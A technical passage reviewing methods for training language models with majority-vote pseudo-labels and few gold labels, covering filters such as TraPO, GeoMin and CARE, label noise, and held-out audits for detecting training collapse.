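In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 labeled problems, and the model averaged 39.4% on a set of mathematics benchmarks. Adding 3,000 unlabeled problems with majority-vote rewards did not improve the average, which was 39.2%.

Labels also add little to a training run that already uses votes. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2026) labeled 10% of the training problems for Qwen3-8B-Base in *GeoMin*, and the average score rose from 42.7% to 43.2%. Wang, Lu and colleagues labeled a random 20% for three Qwen3 models in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, and the scores changed by −0.3, +0.1 and −1.1 points compared with voting alone.

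This is expected if labels mostly correct only the problems they are attached to. Suppose 30% of the problems have a false majority and the trainer labels a random tenth of all problems. The model then still trains on false majorities for 27% of the problems. The labels also push each update toward correct answers, but if the remaining errors push the model in a shared direction (error coherence), the labels only dilute their effect.

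Mixing can even do harm. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a lender's task of assigning customers to credit-limit ranges, with 500 labeled cases and 1,000 unlabeled ones. Adding the unlabeled cases with majority votes scored 97, on a scale where training on the labels alone scores 100. Neighbouring ranges are easy to confuse, so wrong answers probably often matched, as they did in the multiple-choice experiments of Fan, Pu and colleagues.

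### Comparing learning curves

TraPO, the method in *TRAPO*, adds a filter. On each pass through the data, the trainer records a pass rate for every problem. For a labeled problem this is the share of its eight samples that are right, and for an unlabeled one it is the share that match the majority answer. The pass rates so far form a list T. The filter compares the list of each unlabeled problem with the average list of the trusted problems, which at first are the labeled ones:

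similarity = (T_u · T_avg) / (|T_u|·|T_avg|)

The model trains only on the labeled problems for about eight passes. The filter then accepts the most similar 10% of the unlabeled problems, plus any with a similarity above a threshold of 0.4 or 0.5. Accepted problems join the trusted set.

The idea is that a problem the model is really learning should improve along with the labeled ones. But sharpening also produces a growing majority. Suppose the trusted pass rates average 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 over four passes. A false majority that grows from 0.55 to 0.77, 0.90 and 0.96 has a similarity of 0.997. The warm-up makes such growth less likely, because the model isn't trained on its own majority votes during those passes. Even a pass rate that falls steadily from 0.6 to 0.3 has a similarity of 0.88, since lists of positive numbers all point in roughly the same direction. With this formula, a threshold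 of 0.5 would accept nearly every problem. The threshold made a clear difference in the experiments, so the code may compute something else.

The theory behind the filter has a similar gap. Yang, Zhu and colleagues prove a bound on the trained model's error, but their proof uses the majority's share of the vote to estimate the probability that a sample is right. When 90% of the votes go to a wrong answer, this estimate is 90%, even though at most 10% of the samples are right.

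The results were nevertheless good:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics | Science and general questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes on 45,000 problems | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labels | 39.4 | 52.1 |
| 1,000 labels and votes on 3,000 problems | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| TraPO, 1,000 labels and 3,000 unlabeled | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labels | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| TraPO, 4,000 labels and 12,000 unlabeled | 45.6 | 59.7 |
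| 45,000 labels | 45.5 | 57.3 |

With less than a tenth of the labels, TraPO matched full supervision on mathematics. According to the paper's summary, it won on every benchmark, but it lost on AIME 2024 and AMC and tied on Minerva. The comparison somewhat favors TraPO because the run on 45,000 labels took only about twice as long as a run on 4,000 problems, so each problem got much less training. Yang, Zhu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that many passes over a small set can beat a few passes over a large one.

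This model also gained more than 20 points from random rewards. Trained with TraPO on 125 labeled and 875 unlabeled problems, it scored 39.7%, about the same as with 1,000 labels. The labels probably hardly mattered at that scale, although the result could also mean that TraPO used them very efficiently. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which gains less from bad rewards, TraPO scored 20.7%, compared with 19.3% for mixing and 20.2% for full supervision.

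### Telling right from wrong by hidden states

Zhu and colleagues found that TraPO accepted only 12.3% of the unlabeled problems with correct pseudo-labels, and that 81.8% of the pseudo-labels it accepted were correct. They suggest that individual problems improve too unevenly to follow the average. Their method, GeoMin, judges a pseudo-label by the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers each layer uses to represent the text so far.

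The trainer takes the hidden state at the last token of a sample and keeps only its direction, z. On labeled problems it is known which samples are right, so the trainer can fit one distribution to the directions of the right samples and another to those of the wrong ones. Both are von Mises–Fisher distributions, the counterpart of a bell curve for directions:

f(z) = C(κ)·exp(κ·μ·z)

Here μ is the average direction, κ measures how tightly the samples cluster around it, and C(κ) makes the total probability 1. The method uses the two distributions to compute a score d for each sample, which is positive if the sample looks more like the correct samples than the incorrect ones. The confidence in a pseudo-label is the average of d over all samples of the problem, with the sign reversed for samples whose answer differs from the pseudo-label.

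In the earlier group of 20, 11 samples gave the false majority answer, 7 were right and 2 were stray mistakes. Suppose d is +1 or −1 for each sample. If the hidden states correctly classify every sample as right or wrong, the confidence is (−11 − 7 + 2)/20 = −0.8, and the trainer drops the problem. If they misclassify only the 11 majority samples, it is (11 − 7 + 2)/20 = +0.3. A true majority of 11 would score +1 if every sample were classified correctly. The trainer sorts the scores of all unlabeled problems into a high and a low cluster and trains on the high one.

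This filter doesn't need disagreement among the samples, so in principle it can reject a false answer that every sample agrees on, which a filter based on vote shares can't do. Whether it does so in practice depends on the error. Losing track of a long calculation may well leave a trace in the model's hidden states, but those states may look exactly the same when the model confidently applies a false rule as when it applies a true one.

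GeoMin trains only on labeled problems for the first 100 steps. During these steps, it triples the advantages on problems where some wrong sample looks more correct than some right one, to separate the distributions of right and wrong samples. For the remaining 300 steps, it also trains on the accepted unlabeled problems and keeps refitting the distributions to the labeled samples as the model changes.

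| Training of Qwen3-8B-Base | Mathematics | Science and general questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Votes alone | 42.7 | 67.0 |
| 10% labels, mixed with votes | 43.2 | 67.8 |
| 10% labels, TraPO | 43.8 | 67.2 |
| 10% labels, GeoMin without unlabeled problems | 46.2 | 67.0 |
| 10% labels, GeoMin | 47.9 | 69.5 |
| All labels | 46.7 | 70.0 |

GeoMin beat full supervision on mathematics, and the fourth row suggests why. Trained on the labeled tenth alone with the altered advantages, the model was already within half a point of full supervision, which used ordinary advantages. Adding the unlabeled problems raised the score by 1.7 points, a real gain but a smaller one than the headline comparison implies. A fair test would use the altered advantages in the fully supervised run too.

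GeoMin accepted 88.5% of the correct pseudo-labels, and 89.5% of all the pseudo-labels it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about 16% of the false majorities if the vote was right on 60% of the problems, and about 42% if the vote was right on 80%.

TraPO beat mixing by only 0.6 points here, compared with 3.4 in the original experiments, and it scored 1.7 points below mixing on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The three papers on these methods share their lead authors, so the only reason to understate TraPO's results would have been to make its successor look better. In the credit test, the two methods scored 111 and 114, while mixing scored 97.

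### Training without the wrong votes

Filters rest on the assumption that wrong pseudo-labels cause the damage, rather than some other feature of voting such as the loss of variety. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested this by training three Qwen3 base models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, on the 17,398 problems of DAPO-17k for two passes. One run used gold labels, another used majority votes, and a third used majority votes but gave a problem zero weight when the vote did not match the gold label.

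The ordinary voting runs improved and then declined sharply. The accuracy of their pseudo-labels was already falling before the decline. Training stayed stable when the wrong votes were masked. The same happened with Phi4-mini-instruct, a small Microsoft model, and on knights-and-knaves puzzles.

This is the clearest evidence so far that false majorities cause collapse. However, the batches contained only 64 problems, and Wilson and colleagues expect wrong votes to cancel best in large batches. Masking also reduces the amount of training, and there was no run that masked the same number of problems at random to rule out that explanation. Masking is useless as a remedy because it requires a gold label for every problem, but it sets a target for filters, which try to approximate the mask with fewer labels.

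### What a label changes

If the budget covers only some of the wrong pseudo-labels, the trainer has to decide which ones to correct. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure the value of a correction by how much it changes the advantages. If A lists the advantages of a problem's samples under the gold label and Ã lists them under the pseudo-label, the corrective advantage gap is the distance between the two lists:

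CAG = |A − Ã|

The paper's example is a problem about four people who play two-player games. It gives every player's wins and losses except one player's losses, and the correct answer is 6 because total wins must equal total losses. Of eight samples, two answered 3, two answered 4, one answered 10, one answered 6, and two gave no answer. The tie between 3 and 4 went to 3.

| Samples | Advantage from the vote | Advantage from the gold label | Squared difference, each |
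| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The two that answered 3 | +1.73 | −0.38 | 4.45 |
| The one that answered 6 | −0.58 | +2.65 | 10.39 |
| The other five | −0.58 | −0.38 | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 19.5, and the square root of that is 4.41.

When the pseudo-label is right, the gap is zero. When it is wrong, let m be the number of samples for the false majority and k the number of right ones. With eight samples and at least one of them right, the definition works out to

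CAG² = 16·(1 + √(mk / ((8 − m)(8 − k))))

The gap is therefore always above 4 in these cases, and it reaches its maximum of 5.66 when every sample gives either the false majority answer or the right one. The two lists of advantages are then exact opposites, so training on the vote moves the model in the opposite direction from training on the gold label.

If no sample is correct, none earns a reward under the gold label, so the gold-label advantages are all zero. The gap is then 2.83, the size of the vote's advantage vector. But if all eight samples agree on the wrong answer, the vote's advantages are also zero, and so is the gap. The measure therefore gives little weight to problems on which no sample is correct, and none to a unanimous error.

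This ranking makes sense for a single update. If no sample is right, a gold label can only cancel the vote, and dropping the problem would do the same without needing a label. But the deepest errors then never reach the top of the list. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time, a group of eight samples contains it about one time in three. At 1%, that falls to one in 13. A label becomes steadily less useful as a false majority grows, so labels help more early in training. Once an error is complete, the trainer would need many more samples or a worked solution for the model to imitate.

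### Why uncertainty picks the wrong problems

When labels are scarce, the usual advice is to label the problems the model is least sure about. Wang, Lu and colleagues tested two versions of this, one choosing the problems with the most scattered answers (measured by entropy) and the other choosing those whose samples had the lowest average probability. They also tried random selection and selection by the true gap. The last method is possible only in an experiment because it requires the gold labels in advance.

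To make the comparison fair, they restricted the random and uncertainty-based methods to problems with wrong pseudo-labels, so every added label corrected an error. Training still collapsed with all three of these methods, while selection by the true gap largely prevented collapse. Which wrong votes the trainer corrects evidently matters more than how many.

A few possible groups of eight show how differently entropy and the gap rank them:

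| Samples for the false majority | Right samples | Other answers, all different | Entropy, bits | CAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 2.75 | 2.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 2.75 | 4.41 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.95 | 5.66 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 5.66 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing which problems to label by entropy favors those on which the model is guessing. Majority voting does limited harm on these problems, and often none of the samples is correct, so the model learns nothing from the label. A problem whose samples vote seven to one for a wrong answer ranks near the bottom, although a label would do the most good there. Problems on which every sample gives the same wrong answer rank last, tied with those the model has mastered.

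Random selection also wastes labels. In the experiments by Chen, Fu and colleagues, roughly 80% of the groups with a wrong majority contained no correct sample. If the proportion is similar here, about four out of five randomly chosen corrections would only remove the reward for a wrong answer.

One uncertainty-based method, PivotTrace, has done much better. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) introduced it, and *DE-Venus* reports tests of it. PivotTrace counts the points in a line of reasoning where the model's attention to distant earlier text shifts, and treats these as signs that the model is changing course. The trainer ranks problems by the number of shifts, gets labels for a few probe problems spread across the ranking, and uses them to set two thresholds. Problems with the most shifts get gold labels, those in the middle get pseudo-labels, and the trainer drops those with the fewest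 as already mastered. With labels for 29.3% of about 14,000 problems, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 49.5% on mathematics, compared with 49.2% for full supervision.

The two findings are compatible. PivotTrace looks for hesitation within the reasoning, which can be present even when all the final answers agree. It also had a larger budget and discarded the 42.1% of problems with the fewest shifts. A model that is confidently wrong would presumably show few shifts, so many false majorities may have been among the discarded problems. Discarding them keeps the errors from growing but leaves them undetected.

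### CARE

The true gap is unknown until the label is obtained, so Wang, Lu and colleagues built CARE to predict it. CARE uses two small neural-network classifiers. Their inputs are the model's hidden states for the problem and for each sample, the lengths of the samples, the share of samples with a usable answer, and how the votes are split.

The first classifier estimates the probability that the pseudo-label is right. The trainer keeps the pseudo-labels for the quarter of problems in each batch with the highest estimates (a tenth for the 1.7B model on mathematics). It multiplies the advantages for these problems by the estimated probability, so a doubtful label has less influence on training.

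The second classifier handles the remaining problems, assuming their majority answers are wrong. It predicts how many of the samples outside the majority are right, since that number and the size of the majority determine the gap. Suppose five of eight samples form the majority, and the classifier gives a 50% chance that none of the other three is right, 30% that one is and 20% that two are. The gaps in these cases are 2.83, 4.88 and 5.28, so the expected gap is 3.9. The trainer buys labels for the problems with the highest expected gaps and drops the rest, which make up more than half of each batch. Both classifiers then learn from the new labels.

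The table shows average accuracy with a 20% label budget. The first four columns cover mathematics, and the last two cover knights and knaves puzzles.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Phi4-mini | Puzzles, 4B | Puzzles, 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.9 | 14.7 | 25.4 | 15.6 | 4.5 | 12.4 |
| Votes alone | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 | 26.3 | 26.3 | 9.4 |
| Random labels | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 | 26.2 | 29.6 | 10.5 |
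| Labels by entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 | 25.5 | 12.8 | 29.8 |
| Labels by true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 | 27.6 | 71.4 | 82.9 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 | 30.1 | 85.3 | 91.0 |
| All labels | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 | 30.1 | 90.2 | 92.7 |

On mathematics, CARE closed 55% to 100% of the gap between voting and full supervision. On puzzles, voting left the 8B model worse than before training, but CARE brought it almost to the level of full supervision.

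CARE also beat selection by the true gap, although it only predicts that gap. The reason must be that CARE dropped most of the unlabeled problems, while selection by the true gap kept all of them in training with their majority answers, right or wrong. In further runs, the other selection methods also did better when they trained on their labeled problems alone, so it was usually better to drop doubtful majority answers than to train on them. CARE's remaining pseudo-labels did help a little, since scores on mathematics fell when the researchers removed them.

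The budget limits label requests to 20% of the problems in an average batch, or about 7,000 requests over two passes. But up to 40% of the problem set could end up with labels if the second pass picked different problems from the first. The researchers also set the share of trusted pseudo-labels separately for each model, and someone training a model with few labels would have less to base that choice on.

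A less obvious weakness is that CARE can miss confident errors. After a short warm-up, it requests labels only for problems where the first classifier rates the majority answer as unreliable. If the classifier rates a false majority as reliable, CARE doesn't request the label that would correct it, and the classifier doesn't learn from the mistake. Spending a small part of the labeling budget on randomly chosen problems, including ones rated reliable, would catch some of these errors.

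### How many labels are enough

In mathematics, the first few labels bring most of the benefit. With GeoMin, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 44.2% with labels for 1% of the problems, 46.9% with 5%, 47.9% with 10% and 48.4% with 20%. With TraPO and 16,000 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 44.1% with 2,000 labels, 45.6% with 4,000 and 45.9% with 8,000. CARE needed a labeling budget of 40% to match full supervision on Qwen3-1.7B, whose hidden states seem less informative.

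On the puzzles, which problems were labeled mattered far more than how many. With the same 20% label budget, the 4B model reached 29.6% when the problems to label were chosen at random and 85.3% with CARE. For the 1.7B model, CARE used no pseudo-labels on the puzzles, so the unlabeled problems served only as a pool from which to select problems for labeling. The model still reached 21.0%, compared with 20.9% for full supervision.

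### Errors with a different cause

All these filters learn what an error looks like from the labeled problems. Suppose the labeled set contains many arithmetic slips but no problem in which the model forgets to reverse an inequality. A filter may then become very good at spotting arithmetic slips but still accept every majority answer that is wrong because the inequality wasn't reversed.

Overall precision wouldn't reveal this. If the vote on 1,000 problems is right 700 times, wrong because of slips 200 times and wrong because of the false rule 100 times, a filter that rejects every slip and accepts everything else has a precision of 700/800, or 87.5%. That is close to GeoMin's 89.5%, yet the filter accepts all 100 errors caused by the false rule, the kind that training is most likely to entrench.

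Rare causes are also easy to miss. If a false rule affects 1% of the problems, a random set of 100 labels has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. With 500 labels the chance is below 1%, but the filter would still have only about five examples to learn from. The number of labels a trainer needs therefore depends on how many kinds of systematic error the model makes. Labeling 10% of a large, varied set could be enough where labeling 10% of a small one is not.

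Yang, Zhu and colleagues came closest to testing transfer when they trained a model on 1,000 labeled mathematics problems and 1,000 unlabeled problems from other subjects. When votes supplied the missing labels, the model scored 45.8% on the science and general benchmarks, below the 52.1% from training on the labeled mathematics problems alone. With TraPO's filter, it scored 56.9%, close to the 57.8% from training with labels for all 2,000 problems.

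This is weak evidence of transfer, because TraPO had already reached 56.1% on the same benchmarks when all its unlabeled problems were mathematical. The problems from other subjects may have added less than a point. The experiment also varied the subject of the problems rather than the cause of the errors, and a model can misread a question the same way in physics as in algebra. A better test would sort false majorities by cause, leave one cause out of the labeled set, and count how many errors from that cause the filter accepts.

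### Unrepresentative and wrong labels

In these experiments, the researchers started with fully labeled sets and hid most of the labels. Yang, Zhu and colleagues drew their subsets at random, so the labeled problems resembled the unlabeled ones. In practice, problems often lack labels because they are too hard or too new for anyone to have written an answer, so the labeled set would consist mainly of easier problems.

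Each filter would work less well if the labeled problems were easier than the unlabeled ones. TraPO would compare hard problems with the learning curve of easy ones, and GeoMin would have few wrong samples to learn from. CARE chooses which of the training problems to label, which helps only if somebody can answer the ones it picks. TraPO's error bound includes a term for the difference between the labeled and unlabeled sets, but that term is a constant, so training doesn't reduce it. Yang, Zhu and colleagues also found that labels were less useful for choosing unlabeled problems when the model gained little from the labels themselves.

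Labels can also be wrong. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) distinguishes wrong labels that the model never produces from those it does produce. If no sample matches the label, every reward is zero and the problem contributes nothing to training. If the wrong label is the model's most common answer, training reinforces it just as the majority vote would have. This harmful kind of error is likely when the answer key was written by people who misread the problem the same way the model does, or by another model with similar training.

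Choosing labels by their disagreement with the vote makes mistakes in the answer key a bigger problem. When seven samples are right and one matches such a mistake, the gap is 5.66, the highest possible value, so the more closely selection follows the gap, the more of these mistakes it will collect.

Online label refinement tries to repair wrong labels during training. It replaces a label with the majority answer if that answer has stayed the same for some time and its share is rising. In *DE-Venus*, it improved Qwen3-4B-Base at every tested error rate from 10% to 90%. When half the labels were wrong, it added 8.8 points on mathematics if the model never produced the wrong labels and 6.4 if it did. It recovered little when 90% of the labels were wrong in the more harmful way.

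But in consensus training, a false majority can also be stable and have a growing share. If the model never gives the right answer to a problem, a correct label produces no reward and cannot keep the wrong answer from gaining share. Online label refinement could then replace the correct label with the model's error. Trainers who use this method would be wise to exempt labels that a person has checked.

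## Held-out audits

Gold labels used in training are a poor test of that training, because the trainer has already rewarded the model for reproducing them. To check whether consensus training is still working, the trainer has to hold some labels back. An audit against these held-out labels shows when agreement has begun to diverge from correctness, though it doesn't correct the votes or make their errors more independent. If the two diverge, the trainer can stop training, return to an earlier copy of the model, or add another anchor.

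Held-out audits require few labels. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, or about 174 labels. In the GeoMin experiments by Zhu and colleagues, training with labels for 10% of the problems gave a score only one point higher than training with labels for 5%. Using a tenth of the labels in the 10% setting for auditing instead of training would therefore probably lower the score by about 0.2 points.

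Stopping preserves the best model so far but doesn't improve it. Shafayat and colleagues also tried two ways of continuing without outside information. In one, they trained on a fixed set of labels, the original model's majority answers, which kept training stable and gave results comparable to plain voting. In the other, they trained only on the third of the DAPO problems with the largest majorities, and the model kept improving over three passes. Neither method corrects a false majority, and fixed labels preserve every one, so finding many wrong labels in an audit is a reason to look for another anchor.

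### What to measure

The most direct measurement is pseudo-label accuracy, the share of audited problems on which the vote picks the gold label. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, it began falling before test scores dropped sharply, so it can give some warning.

The gap between the consensus reward and the true reward shows how strongly the model favors its wrong answers. The consensus reward is the share of samples that match the vote, and the true reward is the share that match the gold label. The two are equal when the vote is right, and otherwise the gap is the false majority's lead over the right answer. On the problem where the false majority starts with 55% of the samples and the right answer with 35%, the gap starts at 0.20, and three full updates with β = 1 raise it to 0.93. Pseudo-label accuracy on that problem is zero throughout, so it wouldn't show this change. He and colleagues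 log both rewards and treat a widening gap as the sign that the model is exploiting its reward.

It also matters which problems the auditor uses. Keeping whole problems out of training tests whether the model is getting better at new ones. The auditor can also let the model train on a problem with its own votes while keeping the gold label hidden, which tests the quality of the labels in use. The two tests gave opposite results when He and colleagues trained on 32 false majorities. Scores on separate contest problems rose, but an auditor with only the hidden labels would have stopped a run that was still helping. It seems best to use some problems of each kind.

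Audits also have to be frequent enough for the model being trained. In one of the runs by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, so the first audit on a 50-step schedule would have come after the failure.

### Why unanimous answers need separate checks

Average accuracy can rise while a shared misconception spreads. Here is an invented example with 1,000 problems:

| | Early in training | Later |
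| --- | --- | --- |
| Unanimous votes | 200 | 500 |
| Wrong unanimous votes | 20 | 100 |
| Split votes | 800 | 500 |
| Wrong split votes | 380 | 250 |
| Accuracy of all pseudo-labels | 60% | 65% |
| Accuracy of unanimous pseudo-labels | 90% | 80% |

The overall figure improves by five points because the model has learned to solve some problems it used to guess on. Meanwhile, the number of unanimous errors has grown fivefold. Other safeguards are least likely to catch these errors, since a filter based on vote shares accepts them and the corrective advantage gap is zero for them.

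A random sample of problems may include few unanimous votes. In Liu's GPQA test, the four-model panel was right on 76.9% of the questions it answered unanimously and wrong on the other six, which implies only 26 unanimous answers among 198 questions. Twenty right answers out of 26 are compatible with a true accuracy from about 56% to 91%, so even a test with almost 200 gold labels gives only a rough estimate of how accurate unanimous answers are.

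The auditor can instead draw a fixed number of problems from each group, for example 50 with unanimous votes and 50 with split votes, then estimate overall accuracy by weighting each group's accuracy by its share of the problems. If, in the later stage above, 40 of the 50 unanimous answers and 25 of the 50 split ones are right, the estimate is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%.

Another way to find unanimous errors is to plant false statements. Zhou and Lin (2026), in *JuryProbe*, changed a number or a name in each of a set of true statements and asked three small models from different families whether the altered statements were true. They compared how often all three accepted a false statement with the rate expected if the models' errors were independent, which is the product of their individual error rates. Among statements with a changed number that at least one stronger model could detect,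 the panel unanimously accepted 15.9%, about three times the expected rate. Among those with a changed name, it accepted only 3.1%, but this was 18 times the expected rate. For a trainer, the acceptance rate matters more than its ratio to the expected rate, because it is the share of false statements that would be labeled true.

Zhou and Lin use this audit to determine whether a second check is needed. If the panel's errors overlap too much, the same models recheck every statement the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference. On statements with changed numbers, the audit triggered the second check in all ten trials, and the share of false statements that got through fell from 42.7% to zero. All the correction came from the references, as Zhou and Lin acknowledge, and the audit only determined whether they were used. On an easier set of self-contradictory statements, the audit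 didn't trigger the second check in any of the ten trials. Skipping it avoided looking up references for about 28% of the statements and let through an extra 0.4% of the false ones.

### How many answers to check

Suppose an auditor checks n unanimous answers and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)^n. Setting it equal to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

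p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Fifty clean checks rule out error rates above about 6%, and 300 clean checks rule out rates above 1%. One error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two errors to about 6.3/n.

How much an auditor can learn from 50 checks depends on how accurate the labels are. Liu reports the accuracy of unanimous panels on several benchmarks, including HumanEval+, where programs count as agreeing if they produce the same outputs.

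| Unanimous answers on | Accuracy | Expected errors in 50 checks | Chance of finding none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH-500 | 99.5% | 0.25 | 78% |
| HumanEval+ | 95.2% | 2.4 | 9% |
| GPQA | 76.9% | 11.5 | about 1 in 500,000 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2% | 14.9 | about 1 in 50 million |

Fifty checks would expose the panel's weakness in science. They couldn't show that its mathematics labels are 99.5% right, because a panel that is only 98% right would make no errors in 50 more than a third of the time. The nine judges Kohli tested were right on 90.9% of their unanimous answers, so they would average four or five errors in 50.

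Tracking accuracy during training takes more labels than detecting a collapse does. Suppose that between two audits, 12% of the problems go from right to wrong and 7% go from wrong to right, a net loss of five points. With 174 problems and one answer to each, the standard error of that difference is about 3.3 points, so the loss could easily be chance. About 590 problems would give an 80% chance of detecting a loss of that size. Drawing many samples per problem reduces the noise somewhat. The 1% audit by Shafayat and colleagues worked because their model later lost nearly all its accuracy. The 14-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained lost only 4.7 points from its peak, which an audit of the same size could have missed.

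### Combining gold labels with machine verdicts

An auditor with few gold labels can often check many more problems cheaply, for instance by testing whether an outside model reaches the same answer as the vote. These checks contain errors, so their average may be a badly wrong estimate of the vote's accuracy. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) measures the bias in that estimate on the gold set and subtracts it.

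Let f be the machine's verdict on a pseudo-label (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and Y the truth according to the gold label. With N problems that have only a verdict and n that have both, the estimate of the mean is

estimate = (average of f over the N problems) − (average of f − Y over the n problems)

and the 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96·√(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

Suppose the outside model approves 80% of 10,000 pseudo-labels. On 200 problems with gold labels, it approves 24 wrong pseudo-labels and rejects four right ones, so its approval rate is ten points too high. The corrected estimate is that 70% of the pseudo-labels are right, with a margin of ±5.1 points. Using only the 200 gold labels would give a margin of ±6.4 points, and reaching ±5.1 that way would take about 315 gold labels.

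The method's guarantee comes from the gold set, so the outside model doesn't have to be accurate and its errors don't have to be independent of the vote. However, the labeled and unlabeled problems must come from the same distribution, and the machine must not have learned from the audit labels. If gold labels exist mainly for easy problems, the correction will be too small for the hard ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend the method to some kinds of mismatch. The method also corrects only the average, so the trainer still doesn't know which pseudo-labels are wrong.

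A poor outside model can make the estimate worse. If the model were wrong on 30% of the problems, equally often in each direction, the margin in the example would grow to ±7.6 points. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by using the data to set the weight of the model's verdicts, which reduces their influence when they are uninformative. According to *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), people collect too few gold labels when they count model verdicts as gold labels in planning an audit.

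The votes can't usefully serve as the machine predictions on unanimous problems, where such predictions matter most. If f is the majority's share of the samples, it equals 1 on every such problem, whether the answer is right or wrong. Var(f − Y) on these problems therefore equals Var(Y), and the interval is no narrower than with gold labels alone.

### When one audit guides many decisions

An audit set gives an unbiased estimate as long as the model doesn't depend on it. The model starts to depend on it once the trainer uses audit results to choose a checkpoint, change the learning rate or drop a filter, because each choice favours whatever happens to do well on those particular problems. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) includes checking a stopping condition among the common ways to overfit a held-out set.

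A rough calculation shows how fast an audit set can wear out. By a standard inequality, the number of labels that guarantees an error of at most five points, with 95% probability, for all of K possible models is

n = ln(2K/0.05) / (2 × 0.05²)

The guarantee takes about 740 labels for a single model chosen in advance. If the trainer audits 100 checkpoints of one run and only decides when to stop, K is 100 and the number rises to about 1,660. If the trainer instead picks one of two settings after every audit, the run can branch into about 2¹⁰⁰ different models, and the number rises to 14,600. These are worst-case figures, and real audit sets lose reliability more slowly, but they suggest that early stopping reduces that reliability only a little and repeated tuning reduces it a lot. The stopping point chosen by Shafayat and colleagues was also close to the best one on their other test sets,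 which is consistent with a single stopping decision doing little harm.

Dwork and colleagues make a held-out set last longer by limiting what the trainer learns from it. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a result on the training data with the same result on the held-out data. If the two are close, it confirms only that they are close. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the held-out set, as long as the number of times it detects overfitting grows no faster than the square of that size. A second algorithm, SparseValidate, answers only yes-or-no questions, such as whether accuracy is still above 60%. If the answer is nearly always yes, the answers reveal very little about the held-out problems. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also returns only yes or no, and it covers a wider range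 of questions than Thresholdout.

Thresholdout can't be applied directly to consensus training, because it compares results on the training data with results on the holdout, and here the training data has no gold labels. A trainer could work around this by splitting the audit set into a working part, open to any use, and a reserve used only to check whether the working part's results still hold.

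### Warning signs that need no labels

Some signs of trouble take almost no computation to detect, such as the jumps in consensus reward and in divergence from the original model that Shafayat and colleagues saw. A drop in the number of different final answers across a batch would have exposed the runs in which the model ended up answering "1" to every problem.

These signs can't distinguish good consensus from bad, as Wang and colleagues' theory predicts. When He and colleagues trained on 32 problems, the consensus reward also rose almost to its maximum, but the true reward stayed high. A low flip rate, the measure TTRL-Guard is based on, means only that the leading answer has stopped changing.

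Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, use a label-free measure that counts a problem as collapsed when one answer makes up at least 95% of the samples that contain an answer. On MATH-500, they prevented collapse with a bonus for rare answers. The model then more often had a right answer among 32 samples, but its single answers were less accurate than under plain voting. The lower accuracy makes sense because concentrating on the majority answer helps wherever the majority is right.

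The Model Collapse Step, proposed by He and colleagues, is the training step at which reward accuracy, the share of samples whose vote-based reward matches the reward from a gold label, falls below 1%. It can't be computed as defined without gold labels, because the formula for reward accuracy compares every reward with the gold one. The paper describes the indicator as requiring no gold labels, but that description makes sense only for the training itself, which runs on votes alone. A few dozen hidden labels would probably be enough for a trainer to detect the fall, since it is so large.

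He and colleagues use the test to choose which model is worth training with gold labels, not as an alarm. With settings that speed up collapse, their seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and the whole test used 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for ordinary training of all seven. As a signal to stop, it would come far too late, because by the time reward accuracy falls below 1%, nearly all samples give the same wrong answer on almost every problem. On some data, it might never come. In the run by Ye and colleagues that ended with the model answering "1" to every problem, that answer was right about 2.4% of the time, which would keep average reward accuracy above the threshold.

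Label-free signs are most useful for deciding when to run extra audits. A trainer can compute them on every problem at every step and, in addition to the regular audits, check answers against gold labels when the reward jumps or the answers become less varied.

### Errors that an audit misses

An audit can't detect a kind of error that its problems don't provoke. Zhou and Lin tested this by gradually replacing the self-contradictory statements on which their panel had looked safe with other kinds of false statements. Once all of them had been replaced, and without a repeat audit, the panel accepted 42.9% of the false statements with changed numbers, 19.8% of those from a scientific set and 11.1% of those with changed names.

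When all the false statements were new, a new audit with 95 true and 95 false statements detected the change in all ten trials for each kind. When only a tenth were new, it detected changed numbers in nine trials, scientific statements in four and changed names in three. Such an audit would contain only about ten of the new statements, too few to reveal a fairly rare error. In consensus training the problems may stay the same while the model's errors change, so a clean result from step 100 can be just as out of date by step 500.

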